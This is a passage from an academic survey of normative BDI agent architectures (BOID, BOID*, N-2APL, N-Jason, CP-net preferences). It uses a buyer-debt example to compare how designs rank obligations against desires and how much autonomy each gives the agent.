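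All four get their goals from a programmer, so none has full motivational autonomy. The table instead shows whether the buyer's existing goals can affect what it does about the debt.

| Buyer | Operational independence | Motivational autonomy | Norm autonomy over compliance | Freedom from excess restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | Yes | Its goals decide, and it buys the ticket | None, since it has no record of a duty | Yes |
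| Only a plan to comply | Yes, if it controls its advisor | Reduced, since it pays however much it wants the ticket | None, since it cannot refuse | Reduced, since it pays at once although it has a week |
| REFUSE above COMPLY | Yes, if it controls its advisor | Its goals decide, but a weak wish counts as much as a strong one | Some, since its money and wishes determine whether it refuses | Reduced whenever it complies, for the same reason |
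| Stated preferences | Yes, if it controls its advisor | The strength of its wishes can affect the choice | Yes, if some realistic change would alter its choice | Yes, if it also has a plan to pay later |

The argument holds for operational independence, as long as the buyer controls its advisor. It mostly holds for freedom from excess restriction, because the advisor removes none of the buyer's plans. The restriction in the table comes from COMPLY, which makes the buyer pay as soon as it learns of the debt. If the buyer expected to earn 3 before the end of the week, it could buy the ticket now, have 2 left, and still pay the seller on time. The norm permits this, but a buyer whose only plan is to pay immediately cannot do it.

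The conclusion that an unchanged decision cycle preserves autonomy is true for norm autonomy but uninformative. The buyer without norms cannot decide whether to comply with a duty it doesn't know about, so the buyer that always complies has no less norm autonomy. The conclusion is false for motivational autonomy, because both buyers run the same decision cycle, yet the buyer without norms gets its ticket and the buyer that can only comply must give its up.

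Placing the REFUSE plan above the COMPLY plan improves an agent's norm autonomy without changing its decision cycle, so Mohajeri Parizi is right that ordinary plans can achieve this. But the improvement disappears if the programmer reverses the order of the two plans.

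## Fixed orders between obligations and desires

Several architectures replace the order of plans in a file with an explicit ranking of motives, for example one that always puts obligations before desires. This ranking is visible to anyone who reads the program and covers every obligation the agent will ever have. But a designer still chooses it, usually long before the agent knows what its obligations and desires will be.

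### How BOID builds a set of goals

The best-known of these architectures is BOID, which stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed it for an agent that faces more demands than it can meet. For such an agent, choosing which obligations and desires to pursue is a bigger problem than finding the means to pursue them.

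Each of the four components contains conditional rules of the form *a* ↪ *w*. If the agent has accepted *a*, it may add *w*, unless *w* contradicts what it has already accepted. A belief rule might be that paying a debt leaves too little money for a ticket, and an obligation rule might be that a buyer who has accepted an offer must pay. The intention component holds the agent's earlier decisions. A priority function ρ gives every rule a number, and the agent applies the rule with the lowest number first.

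The agent starts from its observations *W*, which no rule can override, and builds a set *E* step by step:

*E*<sub>0</sub> = *W*

*E*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = Th(*E*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*w*}), where *a* ↪ *w* is the applicable rule with the lowest ρ

Th adds everything that follows logically. A rule *a* ↪ *w* is applicable to *E* if *a* ∈ *E*, *w* ∉ *E* and ¬*w* ∉ *E*. This means that the rule's condition holds, its conclusion is new, and nothing in the set contradicts the conclusion. When no applicable rule remains, the agent has a finished set, called an extension, and passes it to a planner that looks for suitable actions.

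*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002), a follow-up paper, adds the requirement that the conclusion be new. The 2001 definition lacks this requirement, so an agent that followed that definition literally would select the same rule forever, because a rule stays applicable after the agent has applied it.

Belief rules normally have the lowest numbers, so whenever the agent adds an obligation, intention or desire, it returns to its beliefs and works out what the addition would entail before adding anything else. Broersen and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

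### One hotel booking, two agents

Dastani and van der Torre illustrate the procedure with an agent that intends to attend a conference in Washington. It has five rules:

| Component | If the set contains | The agent may add |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Anything | Going to Washington |
| Belief | Washington, a cheap room | The room is not near the conference |
| Belief | Washington, a room near the conference | The room is not cheap |
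| Obligation | Washington | A cheap room |
| Desire | Washington | A room near the conference |

Suppose a social agent ranks the components in the order belief, intention, obligation, desire, while a selfish agent swaps the last two. Neither has made any observations yet.

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention: go to Washington | Intention: go to Washington |
| 2 | Obligation: take a cheap room | Desire: take a room near the conference |
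| 3 | Belief: the room is not near the conference | Belief: the room is not cheap |
| 4 | The desire contradicts the set, so the agent stops | The obligation contradicts the set, so the agent stops |

The social agent books a cheap room far away, and the selfish agent books an expensive one close by, although they have the same rules. If the social agent didn't return to its beliefs in the third step, nothing in its set would yet contradict the desire. It would then add the desire and look for a cheap room near the conference, which it believes does not exist.

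Each agent still takes account of the motive it ranks lower. If cheap rooms were available near the conference, the belief rules would be absent and both agents would book one. A selfish BOID agent therefore fulfils every obligation that does not conflict with its desires, unlike López y López's rebellious agent, which never complies.

### Agent types and earlier decisions

Four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues concentrate on the six orders in which beliefs come first, because other orders produce wishful thinking. In their example, an agent believes that it cannot get time off work and that it therefore cannot take a vacation, but it wants one. If it applies its desire before its beliefs, it ends up with a set in which it has no time off but takes the vacation anyway.

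Of the six remaining types, three are social, putting obligations ahead of desires, and three are selfish, putting desires ahead of obligations. They also differ in where they place intentions. A stable agent puts its intentions ahead of both obligations and desires, so it does not abandon its decisions whenever something new comes up. Broersen and colleagues give the example of somebody who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit their mother. This person goes to the cinema unless they reconsider.

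So even a social agent can knowingly violate an obligation. Suppose a stable, social buyer has already decided to buy the concert ticket when the notice of its debt arrives. It buys the ticket, because an intention outranks an obligation. Under the same ranking, it would have paid the seller if the notice had arrived before it decided, because the ticket would then have been only a desire, which ranks below an obligation.

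A designer can prevent this by placing obligations ahead of intentions too. In *BIO Logical Agents* (2008), Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo modelled BOID's agent types in defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. They found that this stricter notion of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. One practical drawback, suggested by BOID's own account of intentions, is that if every new obligation can displace what the agent has already decided, its intentions no longer stabilise its behaviour as they are supposed to.

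### Leaving some conflicts open

The designer can give two rules the same priority, in which case the agent builds one extension for each way of applying them. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that believes it is in a non-smoking area, intends to smoke, and also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention has priority, the agent has a single extension, in which it does not smoke. If the two intentions have equal priority, it also has an extension in which it smokes.

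This seems to leave the agent a decision, which it then needs some way to make. Another component of the 2001 architecture ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner, then the next best if no feasible plan exists. Broersen and colleagues list ways to rank them, such as choosing at random or preferring the extension that satisfies the most desires. They concede that all their suggestions have drawbacks and leave the problem for later research. An agent that chose at random would again be flipping a coin, at least in conflicts between equals.

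Building complete extensions before choosing does have an advantage. Al must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. He would find that duty in the extensions where he does not intend to do the task, so he could consider it before settling the conflict.

BOID's types also do not settle which of two obligations prevails. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes an obligation component that resolves such a conflict internally and passes only the result to the rest of the agent. One version of the 2001 prototype, written in Prolog, does this by trying the rules from top to bottom, so when the buyer has two debts and cannot pay both, the order of the rules in the file again sets the default priority.

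### What BOID* adds

A priority number shows that one rule beats another, but not why. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) raise this objection to the original architecture and propose a revision, BOID*, in which agents also reason from purposes to actions.

In Pandžić and colleagues' main example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original BOID makes the agent help the child if the designer ranks the obligation to help above the obligation to keep the lunch appointment. BOID* adds rules such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break a promise, meet the friend". They call reasoning with these rules abductive because the agent starts from an outcome it anticipates and works backwards to what would bring it about.

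The priority now ranks the purpose of saving a life above that of keeping a promise, so the agent follows the chain from saving a life to helping the child, and from there to the fact that a child is drowning. It then adopts the intention to help if a child is drowning, and lowers the priority of its earlier intention to have lunch. An agent can also form an intention that depends on something it does not yet know, such as the intention to have decaf coffee if there is any.

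This last part of the definitions needs a repair. The agent is meant to lower an intention's priority by setting its number to 0. But when a BOID* agent generates goals, it applies the rule with the lowest number first, as in the original. If the other rules have positive numbers, the lunch would come first.

Pandžić and colleagues expect a truly autonomous agent to rely on its own judgement of the values at stake. Unlike the original, BOID* gives the agent an explanation it could offer its friend. But the designer still decides that saving a life outranks keeping a promise, and the agents in the paper always put obligations and intentions above desires. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace these priorities with rules about priorities, such as a rule that obligations matter more than desires in some situations.

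### Three sources of goals

*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) separates three motives that BDI models often merge. Desires arise within the agent and may conflict or be impossible to satisfy. Obligations are commitments to particular others, often the result of something the agent did, such as ordering goods. Norms belong to a whole group or society, as in the 2000 paper about Al. The agent selects its goals from these three sources, and they must be achievable together.

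The example in the paper is another book purchase. A software agent has a budget of $50 and needs one copy of a book, but through bad timing it has committed itself to three sellers:

| Seller | Price | If the agent does not pay | Motive that favours paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | It owes a $10 cancellation fee | Obligations, ranked by their penalties |
| eBay | $35 | It damages its public reputation | Norms, which put public commitments first |
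| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | It causes some hassle, but owes nothing | Desires, since even with Amazon's fee the total is only $38 |

Each source recommends a different seller. Dignum and colleagues would like a general method for combining the three rankings, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no method can meet all five of the following conditions in general. The combined ranking should depend only on the separate rankings, agree with any preference that no source opposes, and compare any two options that some source compares. How it ranks two options should not depend on other options, and no single source should always determine the result. Arrow studied how to combine the rankings of several voters, and Doyle and Wellman later extended his result to several rankings within one agent.

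A fixed order gives up the last condition, which Arrow called nondictatorship. In the paper's terms, a dutiful agent puts obligations first and would pay Amazon, a social agent puts norms first and would pay eBay, and a hedonistic agent puts desires first and would pay El Cheapo. The lower-ranked motives matter only when the highest-ranked one favours no option. Arrow's theorem thus gives designers a better reason than convenience for using a fixed order, though it doesn't determine which motive should come first.

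Designers can instead convert all three rankings into numbers on a common scale, as ν-BDI does, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a minor penalty. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would then be the same in every situation. Gaining $10 matters less to an agent as its income rises, and an obligation to someone matters more if the agent knows and trusts that person.

They therefore suggest rules of thumb, which they admit are too simple. An agent with two options should choose the one supported by at least two of the three sources (desires, obligations and norms). If its desires and obligations agree but conflict with a norm, it should violate the norm, because it took on the obligation voluntarily and so apparently considered it more important. If its obligations and norms agree but conflict with its desires, it should comply, because other agents might otherwise punish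 it and hamper its later goals.

With three sellers and three different recommendations, the majority rule gives no answer. The agent could fall back on a fixed order or compare the full consequences of each choice. In the story, it instead persuades Amazon to waive the fee, offers to pay eBay but learns that the seller misdescribed the book and that it can cancel the bid, and buys from El Cheapo. It satisfies all its motives by changing the options, a solution that no ranking of those motives would have produced.

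### Goals and sanctions on one scale

In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) rank individual goals and sanctions instead of whole kinds of motive. Their language, N-2APL, extends the BDI language 2APL. An organisation notifies the agent of an obligation by naming the state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction. The agent adopts the state as a goal with that deadline, and the goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the sanction. A prohibition also takes its priority from its sanction, but the agent checks the effects of its plans against the prohibition instead of adopting it as a goal.

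The programmer ranks the goals and sanctions, and the ranking is purely ordinal. A higher-priority goal outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. In the paper's example, an agent reviews papers for AAMAS, a major conference on agents, and for informal workshops. It can rank being late for AAMAS as worse than being late for one workshop, but it cannot determine whether being late for two would be just as bad.

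The agent then decides which plans it can complete on time. A plan π meets its deadline if

ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π)

Here ne(π) is when the plan will next run, et(π) is the total time it needs, ex(π) is the time the agent has already spent on it, and dl(π) is its deadline. Plans that need the agent's undivided attention cannot overlap each other. The agent goes through its plans from highest to lowest priority and adds each one to the schedule if every scheduled plan still meets its deadline and the new plan violates no higher-priority prohibition.

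Suppose the agent has three reviews to write and hasn't started any of them when a family emergency occurs. Every task needs the agent's full attention. The numbers are invented.

| Task, from highest priority to lowest | Hours needed | Due in | Schedule without the emergency | Schedule with the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 4 | 5 hours | None | Hours 0 to 4 |
| AAMAS review | 3 | 6 hours | Hours 0 to 3 | Dropped, since it would end at hour 7 |
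| First workshop review | 2 | 8 hours | Hours 3 to 5 | Hours 4 to 6 |
| Second workshop review | 2 | 8 hours | Hours 5 to 7 | Hours 6 to 8 |

The agent meets all its obligations unless the emergency occurs. In that case, it knowingly violates its obligation to write the AAMAS review and accepts that the conference will blacklist it. It still writes the workshop reviews, which matter less but fit into the remaining time.

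Suppose there is no emergency, but the AAMAS review takes six hours and both workshop reviews are due in seven. The agent writes the AAMAS review and drops the other two. It would drop twenty workshop reviews for the same reason, even if twenty angry organisers would harm its reputation more than one conference could.

Alechina and colleagues make this assumption for computational reasons. Finding the schedule with the greatest total value would be a version of the knapsack problem, which no known method always solves quickly. With ordinal priorities, the time needed to build a schedule grows only with the square of the number of plans, but the schedule may not be the best one. For example, if one plan excludes two others of the same priority, the agent may schedule that plan and drop the other two.

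The method also depends on accurate forecasts. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* points out that N-2APL assumes each plan's duration is fixed and known in advance. If the emergency takes five hours instead of four, the second workshop review will be late as well.

### When an N-2APL agent violates an obligation

A programmer can reproduce BOID's agent types in N-2APL. A social agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals and fulfils every obligation for which it has a feasible plan. A selfish agent ranks its own goals first and may, in the worst case, incur every sanction in the system. The programmer can also mix the two, for example by ranking a family emergency above an AAMAS review and a leisure goal below it.

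Unlike López y López's pressured agent, an N-2APL agent does not need the threat of a serious punishment to comply. Once an obligation has become a goal, the agent pursues it, even if the sanction is trivial, whenever it has a suitable plan that fits the schedule and does not violate a more important prohibition. The agent violates an obligation only when something prevents it from complying, never simply because it would prefer to.

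However, the schedule covers conflicts over time, not money. The buyer that has 10, owes 5 and wants a ticket for 8 has plenty of time to pay the seller and buy the ticket, and it can afford either one when it selects its plans. It would schedule both and find only after making one payment that it could not afford the other. To make it compare the two payments first, a programmer would have to write the conflict into the plans' conditions, as with REFUSE.

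### Norms the programmer did not foresee

N-Jason applies a similar scheduling method to agents written for Jason, an AgentSpeak platform. *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) adds a way for these agents to act on obligations that aren't written into their programs. When notified of an obligation, the agent extracts the required event and checks whether any of its existing plans could respond to it. If one could, the agent adopts the obligation as a goal and schedules it.

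A buyer that has a plan to pay for books but none for debts could therefore still pay the seller, provided the notice described the payment in terms that matched that plan. This helps when a programmer forgot to write COMPLY. It does not help with the duty to insure data in Mohajeri Parizi's market, because the agents had no suitable plan for it.

Lee and colleagues believe this improves the agent's autonomy, although its behaviour may surprise its programmer. The agent mainly gains operational independence, since nobody has to rewrite it for every new rule. It is weaker on norm autonomy, because it adds every prohibition it receives, and every obligation that fits one of its plans, without considering whether to accept it.

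N-Jason agents also read an obligation's priority from the notice, as a number indicating how serious a violation would be. In N-2APL, the agent's own programmer ranks the sanctions. If an N-Jason agent trusts the number it receives, an institution can put its rules ahead of the agent's goals by giving them high numbers. Whoever issues the norm then decides part of the ranking instead of the designer, and the agent has no more control over it than before.

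### What the designer has already decided

| Design | Fixed in advance | What depends on the agent's situation |
|---|---|---|
| BOID | The order of the four components | Which rules apply, and what the agent decided earlier |
| BOID* | The order of the components and the ranking of purposes | Which purposes are at stake, and how the agent revises its intentions |
| Fixed orders in Dignum and colleagues | Which of the three sources prevails | What the prevailing source recommends, and any choice on which it is indifferent |
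| N-2APL | The ranking of goals and sanctions, and the duration of plans | Which goals and obligations fit into the time available |
| N-Jason | The agent's plans, and the priority that the issuer gives each norm | Which unfamiliar norms match a plan, and which fit into the time available |

In BOID, a desire has no strength beyond the priority of its rule, so a weak desire counts as much as a strong one. The same is true for the buyer with REFUSE and COMPLY, but in BOID a single visible setting governs all the buyer's debts. This makes the agent easier to understand and correct, although it doesn't give the agent any more control over the debt.

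N-2APL does better on the test of whether a realistic change would alter the agent's choice, because a new emergency or a shorter deadline can turn compliance into violation. But the ranking itself stays the same while the agent runs. The same is true of BOID, where the program sets the priority function before the control loop begins and afterwards updates only the beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A selfish agent therefore stays equally selfish even as it acquires new obligations.

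Designers sometimes want a fixed order between obligations and desires. Dastani and van der Torre point out that agent types are useful when nobody can specify in advance how an agent should behave in each situation. A fixed type also suits a simulated market, where the designer decides which buyers are honest.

A single order is less suitable for a buyer that would repay a friend before going to a concert but would go to the concert before repaying a stranger. Dastani and van der Torre allow for such cases by dividing a component into parts, so that debts to friends could rank above desires and debts to strangers below them. Each further distinction, such as the size of the debt or the price of the ticket, requires another division, so the designer would soon do better with a notation for preferences that depend on circumstances, such as a CP-net.

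## Declarative preferences between goals and obligations

Immediately after his argument about autonomy, Mohajeri Parizi writes that future agents should represent the choice between following and violating a norm in a "more expressive and transparent manner" than plans do, for example with preferences that order desires and goals against obligations. These preferences are declarative, which means that the designer states a ranking of options or outcomes separately from the plans it helps to select. He and his co-authors first made the suggestion in their 2022 paper on normative advisors.

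### Rankings hidden in plans

If a buyer's program lists REFUSE above COMPLY, its preference for the ticket over paying its debt is only implicit. A reader has to infer it from the order of the two plans and from REFUSE's context condition, which mixes a fact about the buyer's money with a judgement about what matters more.

A stricter condition on COMPLY would have the same drawback as limiting the flight plan to long journeys, because the buyer could not fall back on paying if the ticket turned out to be sold out. Padgham and Singh add that one plan would then contain information that belongs in another.

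Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers point out in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents* that hidden rankings also make programs harder to reuse. Two buyers that know the same ways to pay and differ only in their preferences each need their own script. Hidden rankings are a particular problem for people who design institutions. A simulation can reproduce what members of a society do, but without their preferences nobody can tell how far a policy affects them, because a buyer that pays gladly and a buyer that gives up a concert to pay leave the same record in the market's accounts.

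### How a CP-net states preferences

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact notation for preferences of the form "if C, prefer A to B, other things being equal". Craig Boutilier and colleagues described it in a 2004 paper. For example, someone who prefers French restaurants to Italian ones would choose the French restaurant if the two were otherwise alike, but might not if it were more expensive or farther away.

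A CP-net has a finite set *V* of variables, each with a finite set of possible values. An outcome gives every variable a value. A variable can be a feature of an option or a valuing, such as its speed or cost. Preferences over a variable's values may depend on the values of other variables, called its parents. Each variable has a conditional preference table, whose rows rank its values for every combination of its parents' values.

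Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, give the example of an agent that orders soup, a main course and wine. (The first author is the same Mohajeri Parizi, under another spelling.) At a French restaurant, its preferences amount to these tables:

| Variable | Parent's value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | No parent | Fish ≻ meat |
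| Soup | Main course is fish | Vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
| Soup | Main course is meat | Fish soup ≻ vegetable soup |
| Wine | Soup is vegetable | Red ≻ white |
| Wine | Soup is fish | White ≻ red |

Each row corresponds to a statement *u* : *x* ≻ *x*′. Here *x* and *x*′ are values of a variable *X*, and *u* gives values to its parents *U*. The statement means that

*sux* ≻ *sux*′ for every assignment *s* to the variables in *V* − (*U* ∪ {*X*})

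The two outcomes differ only in the value of *X*. The second row therefore ranks vegetable soup, fish and white wine above fish soup, fish and white wine. The order is the same if both meals come with red wine.

An outcome *o* dominates another outcome *o*′, written Λ ⊨ *o* ≻ *o*′, if every ranking that satisfies all the statements in the set Λ places *o* higher. Dominance can link outcomes that differ in several variables. For example, vegetable soup, fish and red wine dominates the same meal with white wine, which dominates fish soup, fish and white wine, so the first meal also dominates the last. An outcome is undominated, or most preferred, if no other outcome dominates it. In this example, the only undominated meal is vegetable soup, fish and red wine.

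Two outcomes may also be incomparable, which is a problem when ranking goals against obligations. Suppose that, other things being equal, a buyer prefers paying its debt to not paying, and prefers buying a ticket to not buying one. It can afford only one of them. Paying without buying and buying without paying differ in both variables, so neither statement compares them. Some rankings that satisfy both statements put the payment first, while others put the ticket first. An ordinary CP-net with only these two statements therefore does not resolve the conflict the designer wants to settle.

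CP-theories, an extension that Nic Wilson introduced in 2004, solve this problem. They add statements of the form *u* : *x* ≻ *x*′ [*W*], which hold regardless of the values of the variables in *W*, as long as the other variables are equal. A designer can then state that paying is better than not paying, regardless of what happens to the ticket. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues use both CP-nets and CP-theories.

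### Compiling preferences into the order of plans

In 2019 and 2020, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers proposed two methods that apply preferences before the agent runs. A compiler writes a new script with the agent's plans ordered according to the preferences. The agent then runs this script with an ordinary decision cycle, so the preferences add no computation at run time.

The 2019 method ranks adopting a goal against avoiding it. The paper's example is a program that prepares a holiday. It can arrange a flight, which involves making a reservation, or a car journey, which only involves a reminder to check the car. It can pay for a reservation online or in cash. Suppose the user prefers not to pay online but, if they do pay online, prefers the payment to be for travel. The preference about travel depends on the method of payment, but the program has to decide on travel first.

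The compiler works out where each plan can lead by treating the plans and goals as a graph and finding two kinds of subgoal. A subgoal is certain if it lies on every path from the plan to the end of the graph, and possible if it lies on only some of them. Flying certainly leads to a reservation and possibly to an online payment, while driving leads to neither. The compiler can therefore use a preference about payment when it orders the travel plans.

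The 2020 method ranks states of affairs instead, such as having a ticket or being in debt. The designer must also list each basic action's expected effects, for example that buying a train ticket results in having one. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues translate the script into a logic program that generates the possible outcomes of every plan in different circumstances. They choose representative outcomes for each plan, rank them by the agent's preferences, and order the plans to match.

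The new script runs on unmodified platforms such as Jason, but it leaves out the preferences and the expected effects, so someone who reads only the running program again sees an ordered list of plans. Anyone with the original file can see the ranking, which is an improvement, but the agent itself cannot consult it.

Mohajeri Parizi later left both papers out of his thesis, partly to save space. He also came to think that in a changing environment, an agent cannot realistically know the effects of its actions in advance and often cannot feasibly look several steps ahead.

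### Consulting preferences during plan selection

Simeon Visser and colleagues add a preference step to the agent's decision cycle. According to Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, the designer annotates nodes of the agent's goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into steps and subgoals. The annotations describe effects, and a compiler passes this information to other nodes. To choose a plan, the agent compares the options using preferences written in a logical language called LPP.

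These preferences stay in the running program, unlike those in the 2019 and 2020 methods. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues object that the agent must examine its own script at run time, which disrupts its ability to react directly to events. Padgham and Singh object instead that the method ranks plans by their effects or resource use but cannot state preferences that depend on the current situation.

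Their own method, situational preferences, gives each plan a default value and a list of circumstances that change it. They implemented it as an add-on for the agent platform Jadex. For the traveller who can fly or take the train, they suggest these values:

| Plan | Default | Value in particular circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 2 if the airline's rating is below 2; 7 if it is above 4; −10 if there is a warning of volcanic ash |
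| Take the train | 3 | 8 if the journey is under 500 kilometres |

On a short journey, the train scores 8 and an ordinary flight scores 5. The agent tries the train first, and if the train is full it can still fly, because the flight plan's context condition is unchanged.

The designer must also choose how to combine values when several circumstances apply. Suppose a five-star airline serves a long route during an ash warning, and the two values for the flight are 7 and −10. If the agent uses the maximum, the flight scores 7 and the agent prefers it to the train, which scores 3, despite the ash. If the agent adds the values, the flight scores −3 and the agent prefers the train.

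A designer could use such values for debts by giving COMPLY a higher number when the creditor is a friend and REFUSE a higher number when a purchase is urgent. The ranking would then be implicit in numbers spread over two plans, and the designer would have to decide how much a friendship adds to the value of COMPLY. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues prefer CP-nets because turning people's preferences into numbers is difficult.

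### Choosing how to fill in a goal

Their 2022 method applies preferences to abstract goals, which leave some details open. For example, "eat something" does not specify what to eat. AgentSpeak already allows such goals, but by default the agent fills in the details with the first values that work. In the restaurant example, the agent can choose from two soups, two main courses and two wines, which gives eight possible meals. By default it orders vegetable soup, fish and white wine, only because this combination comes first.

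With the new method, the agent looks for the most preferred combination before it selects a plan. The preferences are rules in its belief base, and each has an activation condition:

*G* ≻ *G*′ ← *C*

The agent ranks *G* above *G*′ if it can prove *C* from its current beliefs. For instance, it prefers fish to meat at a French restaurant and meat to fish at an Italian one. At the French restaurant, it now orders red wine with its vegetable soup and fish.

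The search itself is short:

```
for each candidate G
    for each candidate G2
        reject G if an active statement ranks G2 above G
    return G if no candidate has ruled it out
```

If there are *n* candidates and *m* preference statements, the agent may have to compare every candidate with every other and try every statement each time, which takes at most *n*² × *m* tests. The eight meals and six statements about them require at most 8² × 6 = 384 tests.

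The number of tests grows only with the square of the number of candidates, but the number of candidates can grow very quickly. A goal with ten open details, each with two possible values, has 1,024 candidates. With 20 statements, the search could take about 21 million tests. The original CP-net algorithm avoids this search by going through the variables from parents to children and giving each its best value, which takes ten steps for ten variables. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues cannot use that algorithm, because their activation conditions change with the agent's beliefs and their rules no longer show which variables are parents. They describe their method's complexity as equal to that of CP-nets, but they compare it with a result for ordering all the outcomes, which is harder than finding the best one.

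For a choice about a debt, where there may be only three or four options, the cost is negligible.

| Method | What the agent ranks | When the ranking takes effect | What the designer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 compilation | Adopting or avoiding goals | Before the agent runs | Preference statements |
| 2020 compilation | States of affairs | Before the agent runs | Preference statements and expected effects of actions |
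| Visser and colleagues | Plans, by their effects and use of resources | When the agent selects a plan | Preferences and annotations of effects |
| Padgham and Singh | Plans, by the current situation | When the agent selects a plan | Numerical values for each plan |
| 2022 goal refinement | Ways to fill in an abstract goal | When the agent handles such a goal | Preference statements with activation conditions |

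### The buyer's debt as a ranked choice

The following illustration applies the 2022 method to the buyer. It does not come from any of the papers. The buyer has 10, owes 5 and wants a ticket that costs 8, and its debt is due today. One new plan replaces COMPLY and REFUSE:

```
DECIDE
    event:      new belief duty_to_pay(Buyer, Seller, Price)
    condition:  my advisor sent it, and I am Buyer
    steps:      adopt the goal use_money(Debt, Ticket),
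                leaving Debt and Ticket open
```

Debt can be "pay" or "do not pay", and Ticket can be "buy" or "do not buy". The buyer has a plan for each combination, and the only condition of each plan is that the buyer can afford it. Four statements give the ranking:

1. Paying is better than not paying, other things being equal.
2. Buying is better than not buying, other things being equal.
3. If ticket sales do not close today, paying is better than not paying, regardless of the ticket.
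4. If ticket sales close today, buying is better than not buying, regardless of the debt.

Suppose the buyer believes that sales close today. It can pay, buy, or do neither, but it cannot afford both. The fourth statement ranks buying the ticket above the other two options, so the buyer buys it and knowingly violates its duty to pay. If sales remain open for another month, the third statement is active instead, and the buyer pays.

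| Buyer's situation | What it can afford | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Has 10, sales close today | The debt or the ticket | Buys the ticket and does not pay |
| Has 10, sales stay open | The debt or the ticket | Pays and does not buy the ticket |
| Has 13, sales close today | Both | Pays and buys the ticket |

In the last row, the buyer has the same preferences as in the first but a better option, so it pays even though the ticket is urgent. REFUSE gave the same result only because its programmer had made the condition compare the buyer's money with the two prices. Here the preference statements rank the options that the plans make possible.

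The designer can also refine the ranking without editing any plan. Activation conditions may contain arithmetic, so the fourth statement could apply only to debts below 20 and the third to all larger debts. To make a buyer prioritize repaying friends, but not strangers, over going to concerts, the designer needs only a condition about the creditor, whereas BOID would require divided components.

### When the order of plans still decides

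The 2022 method adds preferences to the agent's default behaviour without replacing it. If the search returns several most preferred options, or none, the agent takes the first available option. So the order of the program can still settle a conflict between a goal and an obligation.

The preference step does not apply to an event with no open details, such as the notice of a debt, which specifies the buyer, the seller and the price. If the programmer kept COMPLY and REFUSE as two plans for the notice, the buyer would run whichever came first, regardless of its preference statements. The buyer therefore needs DECIDE to turn the notice into an abstract goal.

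This also happens when statements contradict each other. Suppose the designer adds a statement that paying a friend is better than not paying, regardless of the ticket, and the buyer owes a friend money on the day ticket sales close. One active statement then ranks paying above buying, and another ranks buying above paying. Because each option is ranked below the other, the search finds no most preferred option, and the agent uses the first plan it can afford. A designer would most want the stated ranking to decide in a conflict like this, between two strong demands.

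The published search program can also miss a preference that is implied but not stated. Suppose the buyer prefers paying in full to paying half, and paying half to paying nothing, which implies that paying in full is better than paying nothing. If the seller doesn't accept instalments, paying half is not an option. The program looks only for statements that directly rank one available option above another, so it finds none and returns both full payment and no payment as most preferred. If the plan for paying nothing comes first, the buyer pays nothing. The designer can prevent this by adding the missing comparison, or by stating that full payment is better than any other value, which the notation allows.

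### Four meanings of "transparent"

Mohajeri Parizi uses "transparent" for several properties that a program could have separately. The program may be easy to read, easy to change without rewriting its plans, easy to compare with other agents' programs, or useful for explaining what the agent does.

He argues that explicit preferences make agents more readable because their choices follow from a visible structure. He supports this with examples but reports no study in which people read the two kinds of program. The four statements about the buyer seem easier to understand than two plans whose order matters, but a reader who understands every statement may still not be able to predict the choice. In the restaurant example, six short rules produce a ranking of eight meals, and the authors draw a graph to show which comes first.

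Padgham and Singh worked on simulations that people without programming skills help to design. These users stop the simulation to comment on an agent's choice, typically saying that people in that situation would use another plan, and why. A programmer then has to turn the comment into code. Padgham and Singh expect stated preferences to help users understand and change the program themselves. Their account shows that people naturally give feedback as conditional preferences between plans. However, it concerns simulations in general, and such comments do not test whether people can correctly read a ranking of obligations against goals.

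The evidence is strongest for ease of change, because that ease follows from the notation. To change the buyer's attitude to urgent tickets, the designer edits one or two statements and leaves the plans for paying and buying as they are. The 2019 and 2020 methods share this advantage, except that the designer has to recompile the script after each change.

Mohajeri Parizi suggests that organisations in the same field could share plans and differ only in their preferences. A researcher could then explain a difference in behaviour by comparing two short lists of preferences. He proposes generating large simulated populations this way, but leaves it to future work. However, two buyers with identical preference statements may still behave differently because they believe different things about ticket sales. The statements also do not express how strongly a buyer prefers one option to another.

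Padgham and Singh wanted declarative preferences partly so that they could show users which plan an agent would select and why. With the 2022 method and some additional code, the buyer could explain that it bought the ticket because sales closed today. The search accepts an option when it fails to find a better one, so it returns the option without a reason. The added code would have to go back to each rejected option and look up the statement that ranked something above it. An agent with a compiled script could not do this, because its preferences are no longer in the program.

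### What the added flexibility costs

Activation conditions let preferences change with the agent's circumstances, but they make its behaviour harder to check in advance. An ordinary CP-net with no cycle in its parent relations always has exactly one best outcome, and a designer can look for cycles before running the agent. In the 2022 notation, whether two statements conflict may depend on what the agent comes to believe. For example, preferences for fish at a French restaurant and meat at an Italian one are compatible unless the agent believes it is at both.

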